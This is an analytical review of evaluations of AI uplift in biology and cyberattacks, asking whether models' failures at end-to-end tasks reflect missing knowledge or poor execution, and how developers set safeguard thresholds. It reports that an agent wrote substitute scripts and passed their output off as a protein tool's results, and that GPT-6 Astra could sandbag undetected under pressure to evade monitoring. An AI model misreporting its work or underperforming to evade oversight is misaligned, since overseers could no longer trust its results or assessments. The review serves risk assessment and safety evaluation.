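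With this system's prewritten actions, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 when it had to write its own commands. The researchers used a generous rule, counting a network as a success if the model reached at least one important target in any of five attempts. But with the prewritten actions, the model succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks.

The choice of model made less difference. The researchers tried ten models on a smaller set of ten networks, and each succeeded on six to nine. Small models with the prewritten actions did better than larger models that wrote their own commands. If the models had lacked the knowledge to plan an attack, the prewritten actions should not have helped this much.

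To check which part of the system mattered, Singer and colleagues replaced the broad actions with 19 narrower ones but kept the record-keeping software. None of the ten models then succeeded on any of the ten networks. Removing the models' direct access to the record-keeping software had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks they succeeded on by between one and five.

However, the system supplied knowledge as well as execution. Specialists had built their knowledge into the broad actions, including which steps to combine and how to make them reliable, so a model could choose to move to another machine without knowing how to do it. The success on 37 networks is therefore an estimate of how often the model knew what to do next, not how often it had all the knowledge an attack requires.

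A smaller experiment helps separate these possibilities. The researchers let Claude Sonnet 3.5 carry out the broad actions itself, with up to ten exchanges for each. It failed on all three test networks when it had to handle all five actions in an attack. When it handled only one action and prewritten software did the rest, it succeeded on all three networks for some choices of that action. Accumulating errors could explain the difference, but so could a lack of knowledge about one or two of the actions.

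These models are from 2025 or earlier, and the networks had no defenders. GPT-6 Astra has since taken over a hardened network after working out its own method, so the best models no longer need such help to complete an attack.

The study's clearest sign of missing knowledge is Sonnet 4's failure on three networks, all of which required it to scan from inside the network as well as from outside. Singer and colleagues suggest that the system did not understand that scans from different places can give different results. Better software for tracking the network might fix the problem. Telling the model this fact might also fix it, but the researchers did not try that.

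## Whether people succeed with a model's help where it fails alone

In Singer and colleagues' experiments, software carried out the steps that a model chose. A person can do that too, and in a laboratory someone usually has to, because a chatbot can't handle the equipment. If a model knows enough for a task and fails only in carrying it out, a person who follows its advice should be able to finish the task.

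Novices are the best participants for this test, because when an expert succeeds with a model's help, the knowledge may have come from the expert. Novices can still look things up online, so the comparison group needs internet access too.

A novice may fail even if the model knows everything the task requires:

- The novice may ask poor questions. Someone whose cells are dying might ask how to feed them and never mention the cloudy liquid that points to contamination.
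- The novice may lack manual skill and spoil a step that the model described correctly.
- Time may run out. Cells take days to grow, so one mistake can cost a week.
- The novice may distrust correct advice, perhaps because a website or another model disagrees with it.

Let k again be the chance that the model has the knowledge a task needs. Let c be the chance that the person obtains that knowledge and believes it, and h the chance that the person then carries it out correctly. The chance of success is:

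s = k × c × h

With k = 0.9, c = 0.5 and h = 0.3, only 13.5% of attempts succeed, although the model has the knowledge for nine tasks in ten. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. A high success rate is better evidence that the model has the knowledge, provided the internet group does much worse. If both groups do equally well, the internet may have supplied the same knowledge.

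### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

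Participants had to measure small volumes with a pipette, keep human cells growing, assemble two plasmids, produce a harmless virus, and measure the RNA in a sample. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no protocol and no training on the equipment. Participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The models ran without the safety filters that can block hazardous questions.

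The main measure was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production), which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models completed all three tasks, as did five people without.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
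| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better, and the interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

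The result for the core tasks is so imprecise that it is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Two more successes would have put the model group ahead, and Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

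Cell culture provides the best evidence that models help. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so it could still be due to chance.

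People with models also got further in tasks they did not finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so these are not 21 independent results. In cloning, which group did better depends on the scoring rule. More people with models made at least one nearly correct plasmid (29%, compared with 24%), but fewer made both plasmids without an error.

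Because so few people completed the tasks, the researchers also analyzed all five together. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6. A modest benefit is therefore plausible, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

### What went wrong in the laboratory

Judging by the chat records, the models' advice appears to have been part of the problem. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they needed the models to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, which the models often got wrong. Participants with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

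Better laboratory skills would not have helped someone who had ordered the wrong DNA. But the errors do not prove that the models lacked knowledge of biology. Laurent and colleagues found that models make mistakes with long DNA sequences, so a model could understand cloning and still give the wrong sequence.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a video conveys sterile technique, or the look of healthy cells, better than a written description. This would be a gap in tacit knowledge, or at least in a chatbot's ability to pass it on. Cell culture was still achievable, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at it.

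Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have, despite four hours of training in how to use them. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. People who used the models more did not clearly do better at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out such a link, because it is compatible with heavier use either lowering the odds of success somewhat or more than doubling them.

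Trust may also have played a part. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues argue that beginners often cannot tell when an answer is wrong or incomplete, or what to ask next. In most biology benchmarks, experts write the questions in technical terms, so a model's score may reflect how well it would help an expert more than a beginner.

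Evidence from other laboratory trials is limited. The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also found no significant effect, but it had only ten participants.

### Novices at a computer

Manual skill matters much less when the work is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Ten of them, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English and psychology, answered question sets, alternating between problems with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models.

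Participants could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Most reported little trouble with the models' safeguards.

Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose by a factor of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times "more accurate", but the figure compares odds, not accuracy. The effect is large, although novices with models still got most answers wrong.

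Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the same three scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with models.

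The comparison favours the novices, because they had 90 minutes for each question and the experts had only 15 to 30. It shows that a novice with a model can match an expert who has much less time, but the novice might not match an expert who also had 90 minutes.

Models working alone usually scored higher than novices who had their help. On the molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices with model help. On LAB-Bench, the model scored 60.5% alone and the novices with help scored 42.2%. The models could evidently produce many correct answers that the novices did not submit.

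Zhang and colleagues suspect that people relied on the models too little. They report that 83% of participants with models tried to verify the answers and that 52% were unsure what to do when models gave different answers. These percentages seem to count people once for each benchmark they worked on, since they match a total of 77 and the study had 57 participants. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who can't tell which of two answers is right may discard the correct one.

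Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, while the best model alone scored 21.1%, so the novices may have contributed. But that part of the study covered only 18 questions, with one participant for each. The researchers also ended it early because a few participants had come across questions posted online.

### Longer tasks on a computer

The long tasks are more like the work agents fail at. On ABC-Bench's fragment design task, novices scored 0.78 with help from models and 0.17 without it. Models working as agents had done about as well or better in Liu and colleagues' tests, so the novices' high score does not show that they made up for a weakness in the models.

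Neither group scored any points on ABC-Bench's screening task, although Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the same period, had some success on it as an agent. Refusals may explain part of the difference, but the result still suggests that an agent can sometimes complete a task that a novice using a chatbot cannot.

Models did not clearly help people on the longest task, a multi-step virology design problem. People with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Both groups had received the published paper that describes the method, and Zhang and colleagues think this paper gave people the information they would otherwise have got from a model. If so, models helped on the other tasks mainly by supplying knowledge.

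This is close to the experiment in which evaluators supply the knowledge and measure what remains, but it happened by accident. Only about 15 people did the task. The researchers also mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions, so they had to mark one part of the human answers on seven criteria instead of ten.

### From a protocol to a result

Models can help people without expertise write laboratory protocols, a task that takes no manual skill. UK AISI had such people write protocols for recovering a virus. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9).

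This is also an odds ratio. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, for example, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% with models, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

Models could already write feasible protocols alone, so a novice could have succeeded mainly by asking for one and copying it. The finding shows that beginners can get a usable plan from a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants also had to order the right materials, carry out each step and recognise when something had gone wrong.

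UK AISI is more positive than Hong and colleagues about laboratory work. It says novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard tasks with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it had not published success rates or results for a comparison group, so readers can't rule out that some of these novices might have succeeded with the internet alone. Persistent people may also ask more questions and keep trying for longer, which would link use to success even if the model's advice made no difference.

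### The same hacking challenges with people and with agents

RAND tested people with chatbots and then tested agents on the same challenges. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with people, which UK AISI commissioned and which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. RAND gave 157 participants three attack chains, each a series of problems leading to a complete attack. Half had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

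The researchers found that models generally did not significantly increase people's success at completing whole attacks. On the easiest attack chain, models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without a model, so those results show very little about how much the models helped.

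Novices benefited most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think the models gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue. The benefit may have shrunk after that because the models lacked knowledge about the later steps, or because novices no longer understood enough to ask for what they needed.

Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the people with models encountered refusals, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. This is another reason the results may understate the models' knowledge.

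In April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues repeated the challenges with the agent Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for a total of less than $20. People had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

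That kind of help is what a test of masked competence needs, because it keeps an agent going without telling it anything about the subject. It also means the runs were not strictly end-to-end. In at least one case, an agent built on a different model's earlier progress on the same target, so not every success was independent.

The two studies differ in more than whether a person or an agent carried out the attack:

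| | 2025 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a chatbot | Almost nobody completed the harder challenges | Not tested |
| An agent with minimal supervision | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so it is unclear from the results how much each change mattered. Newer models alone could explain much of the difference. When UK AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated attacks, each generation did better than the one before with the same token budget.

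Still, the way people used the models probably mattered too. An agent receives the full output of each command and can issue the next one within seconds. A novice has to notice which part of the output is important, describe it to the chatbot and copy the reply correctly, and may give up after a few failures. Singer and colleagues' work also suggests that some 2025 models could plan attacks they could not carry out, although their experiments used different networks, and software with expert knowledge built in.

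Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges. The prompts were simple enough to make that a reasonable inference, but the researchers ran the agents themselves and did not repeat the trial with novices. The targets also had no defenders, and some hacking challenges are harder. Opus 4.6 failed most of Fujiwara and colleagues' binary exploitation challenges with an hour for each attempt.

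RAND's results show that people's failures with chatbots are a poor guide to what an agent will be able to do a few months later. The results do not prove that the 2025 chatbots knew how to complete the harder attacks. Zhang and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that human trials can understate a model's knowledge. They compared people and models on the same benchmarks, using models from the same period, and the models often scored higher alone.

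### Which explanation the trials support

If a model's competence is masked, people should succeed with its help at tasks it fails alone. None of these trials clearly shows this, and most could not have. The chatbots in Hong and colleagues' trial could not do laboratory work, and RAND did not run the 2025 models as agents. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone failed few tasks on most benchmarks, so there were few failures for people to correct.

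RAND's pair of studies is still the best evidence here for masked competence, because the agents succeeded without any security knowledge from the people supervising them. The evidence is moderate at most, since the newer models may have known more than the chatbots did, so better execution may explain only part of the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues' results on question sets and UK AISI's results on protocols are strong evidence that models have biological knowledge that beginners can use in written work. The masked competence account requires models to have this knowledge, but so does any account in which they know the answers and lack something needed only for laboratory work. The results are mainly evidence against the idea that models merely recognise the right words in a benchmark.

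Too few people succeeded at the core tasks for Hong and colleagues' result to favour any explanation. The faulty advice on cloning is weak evidence of a knowledge shortfall, because careless handling of DNA sequences could also explain the errors. The cell culture result counts against a knowledge shortfall, but only slightly, since it weakly suggests that the models knew something useful about a practical skill and could pass it on.

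Moderate evidence supports the view that test design accounts for part of the gap. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which group did better at cloning depended on the scoring rule, and in Zhang and colleagues' study, novices beat experts who had far less time. Neither fact explains why almost everyone failed RAND's harder challenges.

A more decisive trial would test one model on one set of tasks in four conditions: the model alone as an agent, a novice alone, a novice using the model as a chatbot, and a novice supervising the agent. Models change too quickly for researchers to add a missing condition later, and new ones came out during both biology studies. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, describes solutions that include shared libraries of standard tasks and test systems that track versions. With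 those in place, RAND could have run the 2025 models as agents in April 2026 and filled one of the empty cells in the table.

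## What a gap allows a risk assessment to conclude

Developers have to decide how to protect a model before anyone knows for certain why it fails at tasks it can answer questions about. They can still draw some conclusions from the failure, but which ones depends on whether the model has the knowledge the task needs and whether the danger comes from the model acting alone or from a person using its help.

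### What a failed end-to-end task shows

| Why the model failed | If the model acts alone | If a person uses its help |
|---|---|---|
| Masked competence | It can't do the task reliably with the tools and budget it had. Better ones could change that without adding any knowledge. | Very little. The person may get the knowledge from the model and carry out the steps that the model got wrong. |
| Knowledge shortfall | It can't do the task reliably, and a better scaffold will help little unless it supplies the missing knowledge. | A novice will probably fail too. An expert who has the missing knowledge may still work faster with the model. |

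An assessor who doesn't know why the model failed can claim only what holds in both rows. For a model acting alone, the assessor can say how reliable it was under the conditions of the test. The assessor can conclude almost nothing about a person using the model without separate evidence, such as an uplift trial.

The table applies only if the test was sound. If the tasks were faulty, the model refused, or the token limit was too low, the failure may provide no evidence about either threat.

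### A model that beats 90% of experts but completes 5% of runs

Suppose a model beats 90% of experts on a troubleshooting test but completes only 5% of its runs on a set of end-to-end tasks. As before, its success rate is k × e, where k stands for knowledge and e for execution. A rate of about 5% could come from masked competence (for example, k = 0.9 and e = 0.056) or from a knowledge shortfall (k = 0.1 and e = 0.5). The troubleshooting score doesn't rule out the shortfall, because the questions may not cover what the tasks require.

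The two models would respond very differently to other conditions:

| Chance of success | Masked competence | Knowledge shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 5% | 5% |
| At least one success in 20 runs at the same task | 62% | 10% |
| One run with a better scaffold (e = 0.8) | 72% | 8% |
| A novice following the model's advice | 13.5% | 1.5% |

The figures for 20 runs assume that the model either has the knowledge for a task or lacks it on every run, and that its slips are independent between runs. An attacker can exploit repeated attempts if they take little time and money and success is easy to recognise, as it often is in hacking. As in the earlier example, the novice figures assume a 50% chance that the novice obtains and believes the model's knowledge, and a 30% chance that they then carry out the task correctly.

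Some claims hold under both explanations:

- Under the tested conditions, the model fails about 19 runs in 20.
- It sometimes succeeds, so the assessor can't say that it is unable to do the task.
- It is a poor choice for someone who has only one attempt.
- Its troubleshooting advice could save time for someone who already knows the field.

The assessor can't claim that the model is useless to novices, because its value to them is nine times greater under one explanation than under the other. The troubleshooting score also doesn't show that the model could cause harm on its own.

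The number of runs matters too. If the 5% comes from one success in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%.

### How soon a masked gap could close

A gap can close without a new model. Better software let Claude Sonnet 4 succeed on most of the networks in Singer and colleagues' experiments, and removing the cost limit raised Claude Opus 4.6's end-to-end score in Shi and colleagues' benchmark. Users can make changes like these after release, so an assessment can become outdated even if the developer does nothing.

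New models can close a gap within months. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its latest system below "High" cyber capability, the lower of the two levels in its safety rules. Less than 14 months later, it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the upper level. Some of that improvement may have come from added knowledge, so the change in ratings doesn't show how fast execution alone improved.

A model that lacks knowledge can quickly get the missing facts from a manual or a web search, but the judgement that people acquire through practice is harder to add. A claim that a model can't do a task should therefore state its date, the tools and budget used, and the changes that would require a new test.

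### The inability argument for cyberattacks

The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues connects a broad claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, to particular test results:

1. Assessors separate conventional attacks, which they can list and test, from new kinds of attack, which they may not foresee. For new kinds, the developer monitors the model after release and prepares to withdraw it if necessary.
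2. For conventional attacks, they choose the easiest ways the model could cause harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target. If the model can't enable these, it probably can't enable harder ones.
3. They choose proxy tasks. For a technical non-expert attacking critical infrastructure, these are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding vulnerabilities and the other on exploiting them.
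4. They set a threshold using the scores of people who have only internet search. The model must not raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
5. They run the tests and show that they properly elicited the model's abilities.

A gap between answering questions and carrying out tasks affects the choice of proxy tasks, because a developer whose model passes the questions but fails the tasks could base its argument on the tasks alone. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on.

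The gap also affects how assessors run the tests. The attacker in the example is a person, so an agent's failure doesn't show whether the model would help them. Goemans and colleagues recommend trials with people to find out, but admit that a shortage of reliable data from such trials makes inability arguments less credible.

Masked competence can undermine the last step, because if a better scaffold would let the model pass, the evaluators have not fully elicited its abilities. To assess the risk from the most sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. They also suggest setting thresholds cautiously, so that a small improvement after release doesn't make the model dangerous. But a cautious threshold may not be enough if the model has masked competence. In the worked example, a threshold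 of 20% is four times the model's score, but a better scaffold would raise such a model's score to 72%.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it can't do the task, although the finding doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted.

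### OpenAI's decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and write reports. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached this level. OpenAI explained that its earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

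The evidence was mixed. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent trained not to refuse. They rated its answers about as highly as a specialist's, but found it weaker when it had to act, for example by using biological design software. OpenAI suggested that incomplete responses and technical glitches might explain the weakness, which would make it a case of masked competence. In a separate test by SecureBio, the agent couldn't install a protein design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results.

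The model's scores varied even between types of question. It beat most experts on questions about tacit knowledge but scored below the median expert when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty protocol.

In the same document, OpenAI accepted failure on cybersecurity tests as evidence of limited ability. ChatGPT agent did about as well as the older o3 on hacking puzzles. None of the models OpenAI tested could complete an attack on a simulated network for a small online shop, either alone or with a rough plan. When OpenAI supplied part of the code for the solution, ChatGPT agent and two older models succeeded reliably. The models evidently needed more than a plan, but the code could have given them either knowledge they lacked or work they couldn't do themselves.

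OpenAI's different treatment of the two fields is defensible because it saw progress towards the threshold in biology but almost none in cybersecurity. It is harder to defend as a long-term forecast, because the models' success with the code showed that they could already do part of the attack, and OpenAI warned that better scaffolds or prompts might reveal more ability than its tests had.

GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance at each step, so OpenAI did not have to resolve a gap like this when it rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still released the model widely, but the rating changed the safeguards required for release. OpenAI strengthened the protections against misuse, isolated the model more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies and expanded its monitoring.

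### Anthropic's decisions on the Mythos models

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, and CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1 because it can't confidently rule this out. It took a similar approach with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a summary of that model's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, and released it with stronger safeguards.

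CB-2 has been harder to judge. In April 2026, the threshold covered significant help to expert-backed teams seeking weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic concluded that month that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached it, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. But Anthropic conceded that many models already met a literal reading of the threshold, because they significantly helped such teams by making them more productive.

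Anthropic therefore changed the wording. By June, the question was whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon, so that a well-funded team would not have to recruit a world-leading specialist. The new wording describes the danger it had in mind more precisely, but gives less weight to help for teams that already have such specialists.

Anthropic called its June decision that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 "much less clear and obvious" than earlier ones. The model scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22% for experts. The most worrying result came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, planning how to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Each of six teams paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. But six teams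 is a small sample, and they produced plans rather than laboratory results.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that the model had not reached the threshold. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgement. For example, it carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

These failures of judgement have more than one explanation. A model that notices a flaw and carries on has the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it (masked competence). One that doesn't realise how often laboratory steps fail may instead lack knowledge that biologists gain from experience.

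Anthropic made a similar distinction. It expected better software and prompts to reduce invented citations and forgotten constraints, but did not say the same of weak ideas or poor judgement. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, although it sometimes misrepresented what papers had found. Better software and prompts reduced the model's failures somewhat, but weak ideas and gaps in knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". This is evidence that poor elicitation does not fully explain some of the model's limits, at least for the methods Anthropic tried.

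A model's poor judgement is less of a safeguard against expert teams, because they can supply some of the missing judgement themselves. Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic had already concluded in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and make the team more likely to succeed.

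Anthropic also gave less weight to high test scores because AI often does worse in real work than on well-defined tests. This is a reasonable way to estimate present risk, but a weaker reason to expect the risk to stay low, because a general improvement in AI could shrink the gap between tests and practice.

Anthropic's decisions also depend on the opinions of very few people. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the Mythos 5.1 decision, points out that only three experts assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic also acknowledged that these experts probably used a version with more pronounced weaknesses than the final model, which modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment.

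Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. It found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating the novelty of a minor variation on existing work (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews developers' safety reports, agreed that the model had not reached CB-2. But he doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a sudden change in ability before it mattered, and he wanted the company to say what result would have crossed the threshold.

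Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on limited capability in its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. This kind of argument weakens as models improve, and it could fail suddenly if the limits come from masked competence. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's report, so it is not an independent test of what the models can do.

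### Whether high knowledge scores should trigger safeguards

One argument for letting high scores alone trigger safeguards is that the missing evidence is hard to collect. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real weapon. In a discussion of Mythos 5, the news site gentic.news argues that developers who wait for proof that a model is dangerous will tend to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. The site suggests intermediate warning levels, which would let developers act on incomplete evidence.

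Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. A developer can loosen a filter that proves too strict, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If that model has masked competence, someone could later build the scaffold it needs. High knowledge scores are therefore a stronger reason for caution before publishing a model's weights than before offering the model through a service the developer controls.

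The opposing argument is that question scores no longer distinguish dangerous models from safer ones. In OpenAI's July 2025 tests, even GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored above the average human baseline on virology troubleshooting. A rule requiring safeguards whenever a model beat experts on such a test would have covered every model in that comparison. The small and uncertain benefit to novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial suggests that judging a model by its answers alone overstates what a beginner could do with its help.

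Safeguards can also burden legitimate researchers. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed many biology questions to a weaker model. It admitted putting broad coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz estimated that the filters for biology, cybersecurity and AI development together affected about 5% of ordinary requests, and he called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. He still thought Mythos 5 probably posed the danger that CB-2 was meant to address, so he supported safeguards but objected to their imprecision.

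*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. It continued to block dual-use research, which could be used for good or harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change helped many biologists, but much of the burden still fell on researchers in those fields.

High knowledge scores are a good reason to run agentic evaluations and uplift trials, protect the model's weights, and monitor for misuse. These measures have little effect on most users and are worthwhile under either explanation. Blocking a whole field of research requires stronger evidence that the model would help someone cause harm, because it is certain to hinder researchers.

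Developers can reduce that drawback by checking who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one such system. The public gets Fable 5.2 with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.
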